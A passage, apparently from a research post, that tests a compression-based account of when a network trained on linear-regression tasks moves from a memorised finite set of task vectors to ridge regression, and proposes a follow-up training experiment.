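for 16 examples, 8 inputs and noise variance 0.25. Picking one vector from a list of $2^{15}$ costs at most 15 bits. The list therefore saves at least 7 bits per sequence. At 32 bits per number it takes 8.4 million bits to write down, which the savings repay within about 1.2 million sequences, or 1% of the training data.

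An ideal compressor would thus have used the list at the threshold where the base network began to move towards ridge regression. The formula with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can still fit this result, but mainly because $\alpha$, which describes how slowly gradient descent learns, discounts the evidence that the network receives. The compression account therefore fits the threshold only by including slow training, and it does not show that a preference for short programs keeps the network close to ridge regression.

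A better test would first train a network to reproduce the finite-task predictor's outputs for a list of more than $2^{15}$ vectors, then continue with ordinary training on the same list. If slow search is the only obstacle, the network should keep reproducing those outputs, because they already give the lower loss. If training itself favours the simpler procedure, the network should drift towards ridge regression while its training loss rises. The network must be large enough to reproduce the finite-task predictor accurately, since a poor copy could drift for other reasons.
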